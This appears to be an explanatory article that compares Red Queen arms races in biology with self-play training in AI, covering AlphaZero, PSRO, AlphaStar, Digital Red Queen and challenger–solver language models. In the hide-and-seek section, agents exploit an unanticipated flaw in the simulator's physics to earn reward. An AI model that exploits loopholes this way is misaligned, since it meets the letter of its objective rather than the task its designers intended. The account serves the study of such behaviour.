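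Vermeij and Roopnarine conclude that less than 5% of three-species interactions should produce Red Queen dynamics. They reach this figure by giving all 64 games equal weight and assuming that every effect is equally strong, and there is little reason to expect either in nature. They also count a trait that moves back and forth without a long-term trend as stasis, even though selection on it keeps reversing.

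### Three modes of Red Queen dynamics

Interactions between species differ in how they move the target. Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three modes of Red Queen dynamics, according to the genes involved and the kind of selection:

| Mode | Genetic basis | Selection | Natural example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating | A few genes with large effects | Favours different types in turn | Water fleas and their parasites |
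| Escalatory | Many genes, or a trait that varies by degree | Pushes both sides in one direction | Poisonous newts and the garter snakes that eat them |
| Chase | Many genes, or several traits that vary by degree | Pushes both sides in directions that keep changing | Lodgepole pines and the crossbills that eat their seeds |

The fluctuating mode occurs when a parasite can infect only hosts that it closely matches. Rare host types then have the advantage, as with the New Zealand snails, and types that decline can later become common again.

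In the escalatory mode, each side benefits from outdoing the other, as when newts evolve more poison than the local snakes can tolerate and the snakes evolve greater resistance. The direction of improvement stays the same, as in a transitive game. The traits' drawbacks can eventually stop or reverse the escalation. In some places the newts' poison and the snakes' resistance are mismatched, which may mean a reversal is under way.

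In the chase mode, the victim can escape by evolving in several directions. For example, lodgepole pines can evolve cones of a different shape, and crossbills then have to evolve bills that fit them. A new defence can change which direction of change is best for the attacker, so a trait that helped it earlier may become useless.

A single pair of species can show both escalation and fluctuation. Wild flax and the rust fungus that infects it seem to be escalating when biologists compare distant populations, because places where the plants are more resistant also have more infectious fungi. Within one population, the changes over a few years look like fluctuation. In laboratory bacteria and the viruses that infect them, escalation gave way to fluctuation as resistance reduced the bacteria's fitness more.

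Brockhurst and colleagues think the difference between competitors and enemies matters, though Van Valen did not distinguish them. Two competitors can each benefit from becoming less like the other. If two bird species eat the same seeds, selection may favour larger bills in one and smaller bills in the other, until they eat different seeds and hardly compete. The pressure that drove them apart then weakens. A parasite cannot escape this way because it needs its host. Selection on hosts and parasites is also often about equally strong, so perpetual change is more likely between them than between competitors. Predators and prey often fall in between, because the prey usually has more to lose.

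Conflict between genes within a species can also keep evolution going, without a second species or a change in climate. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, the X-chromosome gene *Dox* is passed to more than its share of offspring because it impairs sperm that carry the Y chromosome. Another gene, *Nmy*, suppresses *Dox*. Variants of both genes have spread through the population since the genes arose, which suggests that the conflict has gone through more than one round.

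### The Court Jester and the question of scale

In 2001 the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky named the rival Court Jester hypothesis after the unpredictable fools of medieval courts. On this view, species rarely change, split or die out except when the physical environment changes unpredictably.

Michael Benton of the University of Bristol proposed in 2009 that both views are right, but at different scales. According to the summary of his review in the university's *Evolution*, competition and predation shape ecosystems locally and over short periods, while climate, oceans and the movement of continents shape larger regional and global patterns over thousands to millions of years.

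*Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that all of the major mass extinctions seem to have had physical triggers, which supports Benton's division. But the review also gives some exceptions to this division. New groups have often diversified quickly after an extinction, which suggests that the groups that died out had been holding them back. The fossil record also includes several apparent large-scale responses to increased predation.

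Spiridonov and Lovejoy (2022), in *Life rather than climate influences diversity*, found that living things rather than climate influenced diversity over periods longer than 40 million years, whereas Benton expected the physical environment to dominate at the largest scales. They used Haar fluctuation analysis, which compares a quantity's average over the first half of an interval with its average over the second half. Repeating the comparison for intervals of different lengths shows how the quantity behaves at each timescale, and a related method tests whether two quantities fluctuate together.

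Spiridonov and Lovejoy disagree with Benton less than they appear to, because they consider a different biotic effect. Benton includes the predation and competition that organisms face from day to day. Spiridonov and Lovejoy looked for a stabilising effect, in which the rates at which groups appear and disappear depend on how many groups already exist. Such an effect could hold the number of groups steady without favouring any particular trait within them.

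### Fossil tests of particular groups

Studies of single groups suggest that habitat and region matter as well as timescale. Payne, Mannion and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupling speciation and extinction reveals both abiotic and biotic drivers*, studied the reptiles that are more closely related to crocodiles than to birds. This group has fewer than 30 living species but more than 700 known extinct ones, some of which lived entirely on land or at sea. The team built a family tree of 534 species spanning 250 million years and estimated from it how fast species had appeared and died out. They compared these rates with temperature, sea level and the number of lineages alive at the time, which stood in for competition. The average correlations differed by habitat:

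| Correlation | Land | Fresh water | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and new species | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Sea level and extinction | 0.24 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Number of lineages and new species | −0.33 | −0.36 | 0.12 |
| Number of lineages and extinction | 0.16 | −0.15 | 0.12 |

More new species appeared on land and at sea when the climate was warmer, perhaps because warmth made more of the planet habitable for these reptiles. More species went extinct on land and in fresh water when sea levels were high, which may have flooded their habitats. New species appeared more slowly on land and in fresh water when many lineages already existed, as we would expect if the available ways of life were filling up.

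Payne and colleagues also calculated transfer entropy, which measures how much one series helps to predict another beyond what the second series' own past does. It supported most of these links. However, the correlations are modest and some are very uncertain. The 95% interval for sea level and freshwater extinction runs from −0.06 to 0.67, and the interval for sea level and extinction on land also includes zero. The temperature results for land and sea are more certain.

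The pressures on ammonoids, extinct coiled-shelled relatives of squid, varied by region. In *Late Cretaceous ammonoids show that drivers of diversification are regionally heterogeneous*, Flannery-Sutherland, Crossan and colleagues (2024) divided the fossil record of the ammonoids' last 35 million years or so into eight regions. They estimated how fast ammonoids appeared and died out in each region, using a statistical model that allows for gaps in the fossil record. They related these rates to three physical factors (sea level, carbon dioxide and sea temperature) and to biological ones, including food supply, the abundance of fish and the number of ammonoids already present.

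A few links recurred across regions. Extinction tended to be higher when sea levels were high or the water was cool, and new species tended to appear more slowly where ammonoids were already diverse. Most of the other links disappeared or reversed from one region to another. The global record was also biased towards the northern regions where people have collected the most fossils. A global average can therefore make it look as if there was a single cause when the causes differed by region.

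Sometimes the data do not distinguish between the two explanations. Many groups have produced new species more slowly over time, which biologists have often taken as a sign of competition. Condamine, Rolland and Morlon (2019), in *Assessing the causes of diversification slowdowns*, found that models based on temperature and models based on the number of existing species had equivalent support. Both can predict a slowdown if the climate cools while a group is filling its habitats. A newer study, described in the popular article *How Climate Shaped the Origin of Marine Life*, links long-term climate trends to the appearance of new marine genera over nearly 500 million years.

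### How often the target moves

These tests give only indirect evidence about shifting selection pressures, because they measure how often species appear and die out rather than which traits selection favours. Rising seas can destroy a species' whole habitat without favouring any of the species' traits. Parasites can change which defences work best in a snail population from one year to the next while the number of snail species stays the same.

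Fossils show that visible traits often change very little. Vermeij and Roopnarine describe species whose form stayed much the same for tens of thousands to millions of years between short bursts of change. They attribute most of this stasis to stabilising selection, which favours the traits a population already has over departures in either direction. For example, if birds with unusually large or small bills find less food, selection keeps the average bill size where it is.

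A species can also stay the same when its surroundings change if its existing traits are good enough. Vermeij and Roopnarine note that hermit crabs typically live in shells so small that they produce fewer eggs than they could. Many mussels live between the tide lines, where predators are less active, although they grow faster and larger in deeper water. Organisms may also not need to evolve if they can adjust within their lifetimes through learning, immune reactions or changes in how their bodies develop. In other cases, a change that would help in one way would do too much harm in another.

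Physical events sometimes break such a deadlock. Vermeij and Roopnarine argue that improvements that require a lot of energy, such as warm-bloodedness, have tended to appear when warming or geological activity made more energy and nutrients available. Organisms then amplified the change by using the new resources to compete with one another, so the physical environment and rivals acted together.

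Stasis in a shell or skeleton is weak evidence about traits that fossils rarely preserve, such as resistance to disease. The fossil record is also usually too coarse to show a trait that shifts back and forth within a few years, as the lizards' throat colours did. The immune defences that selection favours in an animal can therefore change quickly while the favoured bone shape hardly changes.

The pace of evolution varies even between enemies. Brockhurst and colleagues expect it to be fastest when a parasite has just moved to a new host, because neither side has yet adapted to the other. Tuberculosis may be an example in people. It became a human disease after humans began living in cities, and granulysin, a gene associated with resistance to it, carries one of the strongest signs of selection in the human lineage.

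## What stays fixed and what changes in self-play?

Fossils and field studies give biologists only a partial record of how the pressures on a species have changed. Self-play is easier to study because developers can save any past version of an agent and play it against any later one. They also choose the scoring rule, so they know whether it has stayed the same.

### One turn of the training loop

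AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from nothing but the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built it around a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The network's parameters start out random. Training then repeats four steps:

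1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it searches through 800 simulated continuations, which the network guides, and it tends to choose the moves that the search explored most.
2. When the game ends, the rules of the game give the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities come closer to those that the search produced.
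4. The updated network plays both sides in later games.

The loss for a position is

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\mathsf T}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the result, $v$ the network's estimate of it, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ the search's move probabilities and $\mathbf{p}$ the network's. The last term discourages large parameters.

This formula, the rules and the value of a win never change, but the numbers that go into the formula do, because the program generates them. For example, being a pawn ahead can decide a game between strong players, but it is worth almost nothing between two random players, who will both make much bigger mistakes. The correct estimate $v$ for the same position therefore changes as the network improves. In the earlier photograph example, this would be like relabelling the photographs during training.

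The opponent also changes quickly. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours and updated its network 700,000 times, or about once every 63 games. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, changed opponents less often. The best version so far generated all the training games until a new version beat it by a margin of 55% and replaced it.

Perfect play in chess stays fixed, even though the best reply to the current opponent keeps changing. In principle, it guarantees a player the best result that can be forced against any opponent, which most experts believe is a draw. Nobody has computed perfect play, so AlphaZero could not train towards it directly, but training against a changing series of opponents can still bring a player closer to it.

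### Measuring progress when the opponent improves too

We can't measure an agent's progress by its score against itself. If it plays both sides equally often and a draw counts as half a win, it scores 50% against an exact copy however well it plays. In the notation used earlier, $\phi(v, v) = 0$ for every agent $v$.

Developers can measure progress by keeping old versions of the agent and playing the new one against them. They usually turn the results into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If two players have ratings $R_a$ and $R_b$, the first player's expected score is

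$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

Silver and colleagues rated versions of AlphaZero using a tournament that included an outside program with a known rating. In chess this was Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. AlphaZero overtook it after four hours of training, and the fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. Because Stockfish took no part in the training, these results are better evidence of general skill than wins over AlphaZero's own earlier versions.

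Elo ratings assume that skill is transitive. If three agents form a ring in which each beats the next 64% of the time, their ratings must be equal, so Elo predicts 50% in every pairing. Ratings can also exaggerate progress if each version plays only the one before it. After four successive gains of 100 points, the ratings predict that the fifth version will score 91% against the first, but in a cyclic game it might lose.

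In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to see this difference. Their plots of "current individual versus ancestral opponent" show how the best individual of each generation does against the best opponents from every earlier generation. A simplified version for a single line of agents, in which version 6 plays each of its predecessors, might look like this:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
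|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win |
| Cycling through rock, paper and scissors | Loss | Win | Tie | Loss | Win |

Version 6 beats version 5 in both rows, so a developer who tested only against the latest opponent could not tell them apart.

Beating every ancestor doesn't guarantee success against new opponents. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress, against current competitors, from historical progress, against past ones, and global progress, against new ones. They found no evidence of long-term global progress in earlier competitive coevolution experiments. The most common outcome was a cycle in which similar strategies repeatedly disappeared and returned.

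To test for global progress, developers need held-out opponents, which the agent never faced in training. One such opponent is not enough if the game has cycles. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) points out that games against a single type of opponent cannot establish how strong a strategy is. Superhuman Go programs, which easily beat ordinary strong players, have since lost to opponents trained specifically to exploit them.

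### Why some games cycle more than others

Balduzzi and colleagues regard transitive games as the natural setting for self-play. In other games, self-play can improve an agent against one opponent while making it worse against another. Most games that people play have both transitive and non-transitive parts. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed how the two fit together.

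The height of the spinning top represents transitive strength, and its width at each height represents how many strategies of about that strength beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to all the others. The middle is very wide because there are many ways to play moderately well, each with its own weaknesses. The top narrows again because the best players have few weaknesses to exploit.

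The middle is very wide in Go, where Czarnecki and colleagues prove that there is a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, each strategy has an identity number, encoded in where it places its first stones. Each strategy decodes its opponent's number, and a table determines which of the two gives up the game. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. The proof shows that the rules of Go allow such cycles, but not that ordinary training runs into them, since nobody would play Go like this.

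Training can escape a cycle if the agent has to beat several opponents at once. Suppose a game has rock, paper, scissors and a master strategy that beats all three. An agent that only has to beat its latest version can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without finding the master strategy. If it has to beat rock, paper and scissors at once, only the master strategy works. The required set of opponents is largest in the middle of the spinning top and shrinks towards the tip. Agents that begin by imitating skilled humans start higher up, so they may need a less varied set of opponents.

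Czarnecki and colleagues tested nine real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II, and found the spinning-top shape in all of them. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random choices of standard search programs, including some designed to lose. They then recorded the result of every pairing and grouped the players by strength.

They then simulated learning with a fixed-size population. At each step, the weakest available player that could beat the population on average replaced its oldest member. Small populations cycled in all nine games. Above a critical size, which varied by game, the population reached the best players in almost every experiment. Populations of every size cycled in an artificial game with purely cyclic skill, while a single agent was enough in a purely transitive one.

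The evidence has some gaps. Tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ distinct strategies, so 1,000 players are a tiny sample. The method of generating those players may also affect the shape. The version of Go used a board of only 3 × 3 points. The StarCraft players came from a trained system whose developers had already tried to make it robust. The simulated learners picked from a ready-made list of players, whereas a neural network has to discover new strategies.

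### How training against the past changes the target

Fictitious self-play trains an agent to do well against the average of all its past opponents. If these are $w_1, \dots, w_t$, the effective objective for an agent $v$ is

$$J_t(v) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\phi(v, w_i)$$

and adding one more opponent changes it by

$$J_{t+1}(v) - J_t(v) = \frac{\phi(v, w_{t+1}) - J_t(v)}{t+1}$$

If results range from −1 to 1, the tenth opponent can change an agent's average score by at most 0.2 and the hundredth by at most 0.02. The target therefore changes more and more slowly, however different the new opponents are.

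It may never stop, though. For example, an agent might start with a history of one game of rock and always play the best reply to its whole history, keeping its current choice if two are equally good. It plays paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. The best reply keeps cycling, but each run is longer than the last, and the shares of the three options in the history approach one third. An agent that plays a random option from this history therefore becomes hard to exploit, even though the latest best reply is always easy to beat.

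Natural selection has no general equivalent of this archive. A parasite does not have to infect host types that died out long ago, so it can lose the ability to infect them and face the same problem if they return.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which choose opponents more selectively. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. PSRO starts with a random policy and keeps a table of how all the policies so far perform against one another. It uses the table to calculate a mixture of policies to serve as the opponent, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds the new policy to the table and repeats.

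The opponents are fixed while each new policy trains, so each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a stationary target. The target moves only between rounds, when the mixture changes. If the mixture is an equilibrium of the table, weak old policies can drop out of it. In rock–paper–scissors, if the table contains only rock and paper, the opponent always plays paper, so the next policy learns scissors. With all three in the table, the opponent plays each a third of the time, no policy can beat it on average, and the target stops moving.

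Such a sudden change can also happen late in training, because a strong new policy may displace all the earlier ones. Fictitious self-play would give that policy only a small weight. If PSRO puts all the weight on the newest policy, it becomes repeated best response, which is close to simple self-play and can cycle in the same way.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared two forms of PSRO with self-play in games based on Colonel Blotto, in which players divide limited resources between several contests. These games are highly non-transitive, and both forms of PSRO did much better than self-play. PSRO requires more computation as the table grows, since every new policy must play all the others. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) adapts the approach to policies that language models write as readable code.

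Another remedy is to keep one opponent fixed for a while. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, score each individual on its results against both a saved "marker" opponent and the current population. The marker changes only when the population has improved enough. In ordinary rock–paper–scissors, this brought players much closer to equal shares, while the same evolutionary method without a marker ended slightly further away than it began. In a version with 1,000 options, the marker method reduced the distance from equilibrium by only about 4%, compared with over 90% for PSRO.

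### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind used a larger system of past and present opponents for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build economies and armies while seeing only part of the map. Its *AlphaStar* (2019) announced an agent that reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the agent ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

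All of AlphaStar's agents first learned from records of human games. They then trained in a league whose members included frozen copies of earlier agents. As KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) explains, the league had three kinds of agent with different opponents:

| Agent | Trains against | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and all past players | Become strong overall |
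| Main exploiter | Current main agents | Find the main agents' weaknesses |
| League exploiter | All past players | Find weaknesses across the league |

When exploiters add a frozen copy of themselves to the league, they can reset to the version that had learned only from humans. This lets them look for a new weakness instead of building on the last one.

The main agents also met difficult opponents more often. In a simplified version where opponents appear in proportion to their win rate, one that beats the main agent 50% of the time appears five times as often as one that wins 10% of the time. Once the main agent learns to beat an opponent, that opponent appears less often and training shifts to another weakness. A new exploiter can become a large part of the target as soon as it starts winning, however long the history is, so the league does not automatically slow down the way an equal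 average over all past opponents does.

The rules of StarCraft stayed the same throughout, but a main exploiter and a main agent had different effective objectives at any given moment because they faced different opponents. The league also took a lot of computation to run. *TStarBot-X* (2020) tried AlphaStar's approach with one main agent and four exploiters, generating training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed.

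### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) varied how many past opponents an evolving program had to face. The researchers had a language model write and modify programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share one memory and take turns executing instructions. A warrior can crash a rival by writing an invalid instruction at the address the rival will execute next. Some warriors overwrite memory at many addresses, some copy themselves, and others scan for enemies before attacking.

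The scoring rule rewards both surviving and eliminating rivals. At each moment, the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points equally. In a two-warrior battle worth two points in total, if one warrior crashes halfway through and the other survives to the end, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser gets 0.5. Every experiment used this rule, but the opponents varied.

The first experiment used fixed opponents. For each of 294 human-written warriors, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate 1,000-step search for a program that could beat it. The language model GPT-4.1 mini proposed changes, and the search kept the best program found for each of many styles of play. Together, the resulting specialists beat 89.1% of the human warriors and beat or tied 96.3%, but each specialist beat or tied only 27.9% on average. The collective scores can be high even if every specialist is narrow, because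 a human warrior counts as beaten or tied if any one specialist manages it.

In the second experiment, the opponents changed. Each run began with one of 96 human-written warriors and searched for a program to beat it. Each later round searched for a program that could do well against earlier winners. The number of earlier winners in each battle, called the history length, varied from 1 to 10. Each round replaced the whole opposition when the history length was 1. When it was 10, the runs kept all previous warriors, so each new one made up a smaller share of the opposition and changed the target less.

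Kumar and colleagues tested the winners one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors. The average share that a winner beat or tied rose over the rounds at every history length. One of the better programs beat 80% of the human-written warriors and tied another 4%, but the researchers selected it as an example, and it was not a typical result.

The programs' behaviour, measured by their scores against each human-written opponent, also became more similar across the 96 runs. Their source code did not, so they were reaching similar results by different means. *Digital Red Queen*, a summary by Sakana AI, which carried out the work with MIT, compares this with birds and bats evolving wings separately.

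This convergence was weak. It appeared only in statistics over many runs, and the fitted trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Behaviour also changed more slowly within each run as the rounds went on. This slowdown is partly expected, because the target also moves more slowly, so the similarity between separate runs is more surprising.

Extending the history from 1 to 10 reduced the number of rock–paper–scissors cycles among three winners by 77%. Older opponents thus reduced cycling, as the four-strategy example would suggest.

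The experiments do not establish that a moving target caused the increase in general ability. Later winners came from more rounds of search, and each round could start from the code of all previous winners, even when the history length was 1. A fair test would give the same amount of search to a program facing a fixed group of equally varied opponents. The results also come from one game and mostly from one small language model, though early trials with larger models showed no significant improvement.

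Digital Red Queen is also less like coevolution than its name implies, because old warriors never adapt to the new ones. Each round is a search against fixed opponents. Sakana AI suggests that future experiments could let many programs evolve at the same time.

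## Do arms races produce open-ended gains in ability?

The programs in Digital Red Queen became better at beating warriors they had never met, but the opponents they trained against were frozen. In an arms race both sides adapt, which can have several results. The competitors may keep changing without either one improving, as rock–paper–scissors players do. A particular trait may escalate, such as a newt's poison. Or the competitors may gain general ability and also get better at tasks outside the contest. Many AI developers hope for open-ended gains in general ability, meaning gains that continue for as long as training does.

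### Running for life and running for dinner

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs considered what gives one side an advantage. Their best-known answer is the life–dinner principle. A rabbit that loses a chase with a fox loses its life, but a fox that loses misses only its dinner and can try again. Selection should therefore be stronger on rabbits and keep them ahead.

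McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, found that this conclusion often fails even when the premise is true. In their first model, each predator attacks at a rate $a$ and succeeds with probability $p$. With $N_x$ prey and $N_y$ predators, the death rates are

$$\text{prey: } \mu_x + ap\,\frac{N_y}{N_x} \qquad\qquad \text{predators: } \mu_y + \frac{b}{ap}$$

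where $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ cover deaths from other causes and $b$ measures how easily failed hunts lead to starvation. The strength of selection is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in $p$. The algebra reduces to a simple comparison: selection is stronger on whichever species owes a larger share of its deaths to the hunt, whether by being caught or by starving.

If foxes cause half of all rabbit deaths and starvation causes 20% of fox deaths, selection is 2.5 times as strong on the rabbits. If rabbits become ten times as common and each fox kills as many as before, foxes cause only about 9% of rabbit deaths, and selection is stronger on the foxes. This illustrates the rare-enemy principle, that abundant prey evolve little in response to a rare predator. Prey usually outnumber their predators, so McLean and colleagues conclude that the life–dinner principle holds if all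 else is equal, but that other factors easily override it. In their second model, where the faster animal wins each chase, the predators' success rate often settled at an intermediate value.

Dawkins and Krebs described several ways an arms race can end. One side may drive the other extinct. One may reach its own optimum and prevent the other from doing the same. Both may settle at a local optimum, as flowers and bees seem to have done. Some races have no stable end and cycle continuously. Escalation can also harm everyone involved. Dawkins and Krebs suggest that competition between males of the same species may explain why many lineages evolve larger bodies, and even why some die out.

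Arms races can produce narrow abilities. Birds that cuckoos exploit are very good at recognising cuckoo eggs but very bad at recognising cuckoo chicks, and Dawkins and Krebs thought arms races might help explain the difference.

### Escalation in newts and snakes

Rough-skinned newts carry tetrodotoxin, a poison that acts on the sodium channels nerves and muscles need to fire (*The skin microbiome facilitates adaptive tetrodotoxin production in poisonous newts*). Garter snakes that eat the newts have evolved resistance through small changes to the sodium channel in their muscles.

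*Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (2008) compared the newts' poison with the snakes' resistance in many places and found them roughly matched in most. Both ranged from ancestral levels to several orders of magnitude higher, and the escalation seems to have happened more than once. *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution* (2020) also found that the snakes' resistance predicted the newts' poison along a north–south line of sites. Both studies compared different places, so they show the likely course of the race without recording it over time.

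In some places the snakes have become so resistant that, according to *A proposal to sequence the genome of a garter snake (Thamnophis sirtalis)*, they have escaped the arms race. If a snake can safely eat even the most poisonous newts, being slightly more poisonous doesn't protect a newt. The race in these places therefore stopped after enormously increasing the newts' toxicity and the snakes' resistance. A sodium channel that resists tetrodotoxin also doesn't help a snake find food or avoid hawks.

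### Sisyphean arms races

Scott and Queller (2019), in *Long‐term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric model*, simulated an arms race that continues without lasting gains. Fisher's geometric model treats adaptation as movement towards an optimum, the point where fitness is highest. Random mutations arise one at a time, and those that bring the population closer tend to spread. Without a rival, the population soon gets close to the optimum and almost stops evolving.

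Scott and Queller added a rival by making the trait a shared outcome, such as the probability that a parasite infects a host. The parasite does best when this probability is high and the host when it is low. If $z$ is the outcome and $o_i$ is the best value for side $i$, that side's fitness is

$$w_i = e^{-\omega(o_i - z)^2}$$

where $\omega$ sets how quickly fitness falls away from the optimum. In one of their simulations $\omega$ was 1/2 and the two optima were at about 0.67 and −0.67, so both sides had a fitness of 0.8 at $z = 0$. From there, a mutation that moves $z$ to 0.1 raises one side's fitness to 0.85 and lowers the other's to 0.74. The other side then has more to gain from a mutation that moves $z$ back.

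Both sides kept evolving even though their optima never moved, and neither stayed near its optimum. Scott and Queller call this a Sisyphean arms race, after the man in Greek myth who had to push a boulder uphill forever. They also simulated a physical environment that shifted the optimum by the same amounts but in random directions. Fitness was lower under conflict than in this environment, because a rival's adaptations usually do harm, while random changes help about as often as they harm.

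In the model, stronger selection or a larger supply of mutations usually gave one side an advantage, but with diminishing returns, because the side that was ahead was close to its optimum and had fewer improvements left than its opponent. Neither side won completely, although the model left out extinction, which could end a real race. Real races may also last longer than a contest over a single trait because several abilities affect the outcome. If gazelles become more agile, for example, cheetahs may evolve more agility at the expense of speed, which leaves room for speed to improve later.

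### When competition creates new problems to solve

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue that competition can also lead to new kinds of ability. They imagine a one-player version of Go in which the aim is to surround as much of the board as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones around the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Two-player Go, in which an opponent places white stones, has kept people occupied for thousands of years because the players create an autocurriculum by setting each other new problems.

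In 2019, OpenAI published a well-known example in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Teams of hiders and seekers played in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps, some of which they could move and lock in place. The hiders earned a reward while all of them were out of sight and a penalty while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' rewards were the opposite. The seekers could not move at the start of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Nothing in the scoring rule rewarded using the objects. Over hundreds of millions of games, the following strategies appeared in turn:

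1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. The hiders built shelters out of boxes and walls.
3. The seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. The hiders took the ramps away or locked them before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them up to the shelters.
6. The hiders locked the boxes as well before the seekers could move.

Seekers rode boxes by exploiting the simulator's physics. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, and it could do this even while standing on a box and holding it, so the box moved too. The designers had not anticipated this, but the scoring rule rewarded it like any other way of finding the hiders.

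OpenAI then tested whether the skills from the autocurriculum's six stages of strategy transferred to five new tasks that involved memory and handling objects. On three of the tasks, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster and scored higher than agents that started from scratch and agents that had first trained on a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The gains were modest, and the hide-and-seek agents still needed further training to learn the new tasks.

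POET, a system from Uber's AI laboratory in the same year, changes the environments along with the agents. Each agent controls a two-legged walker on its own simulated obstacle course. POET makes altered copies of the courses, keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and sometimes moves a walker to another course if it does better there. Some walkers learned to cross courses that walkers trained from scratch on those same courses could not. Courses aren't rewarded when walkers fall, so this is not an arms race, but it still produces a sequence of new challenges.

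### Cycling, forgetting and one-sided contests

An autocurriculum can stop producing anything new. One cause is cycling, as in rock–paper–scissors. In a game of hide-and-seek with two rooms and no objects, for example, the hiders move to whichever room the seekers search second, the seekers learn to search that room first, and the hiders move back.

Forgetting can cause the same kind of repetition even when one strategy would work against every opponent. Suppose a chess program learns to defend against a crude early attack with the queen. Once its opponents stop using the attack, the program is no longer rewarded for defending against it, and training on other positions may overwrite what it learned. The old attack can then win again, which is one reason to keep training against older opponents. But some forgetting is harmless. Leibo and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several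 standard human sequences of moves and later abandoned some of them, presumably because it had found better ones.

Learning also stops when one side always wins. Several of the language-model systems below use a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

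Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight attempts earn 1 for succeeding and the rest earn 0, each success has an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce.

In Scott and Queller's simulations, the losing side gained fitness from any small step towards its optimum. But when a reward records only success or failure, a learner that improves and still fails gets no more reward than before.

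### Language models that set their own problems

To avoid one-sided contests, developers can train one copy of a language model to set problems of suitable difficulty for another copy. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, describe several systems in which a challenger writes problems and a solver answers them. Two of these are Absolute Zero and R-Zero. With eight attempts at each problem, they would reward the challenger as follows:

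| Correct attempts out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before a penalty for repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas stay fixed, but the effective objective changes as the solver improves. R-Zero's challenger gets the full reward for a problem that the solver gets right half the time, but nothing for the same problem once the solver always gets it right.

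Absolute Zero sets programming tasks and runs the code to check the answers, whereas R-Zero has no outside check and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, training rewards that answer and makes it more likely. The solver's own learning can therefore change which answers earn a reward.

Yu and colleagues compared R-Zero and Absolute Zero on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, using two of the open Qwen3 language models. They ran R-Zero themselves and took the Absolute Zero results from an earlier paper. R-Zero raised the average score of the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, from 49.9 to 53.7, while Absolute Zero raised it to 52.8. Both systems therefore improved skills they had not trained on directly.

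But R-Zero's gains levelled off early. A measure of the variety of its questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The measure later recovered, but mainly because the questions had become extremely long and so contained more distinct pairs of words. Yu and colleagues think the questions also became harder mostly because of their length, rather than because they required deeper reasoning.

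Their own system, R-Few, shows the challenger up to five human-written examples before it writes a question, and trains the solver on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty. Using 5% of a collection of 232,000 human examples, R-Few raised the average score to 56.7. The questions stayed varied and steady in length. The scores still levelled off, but later and higher than R-Zero's.

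A further test suggests that training the challenger produced only part of the gain. When Yu and colleagues used R-Few without training the challenger, the average mathematics score fell from 71.0 to 68.0. The untrained model had averaged 63.3, so about three-fifths of the improvement remained.

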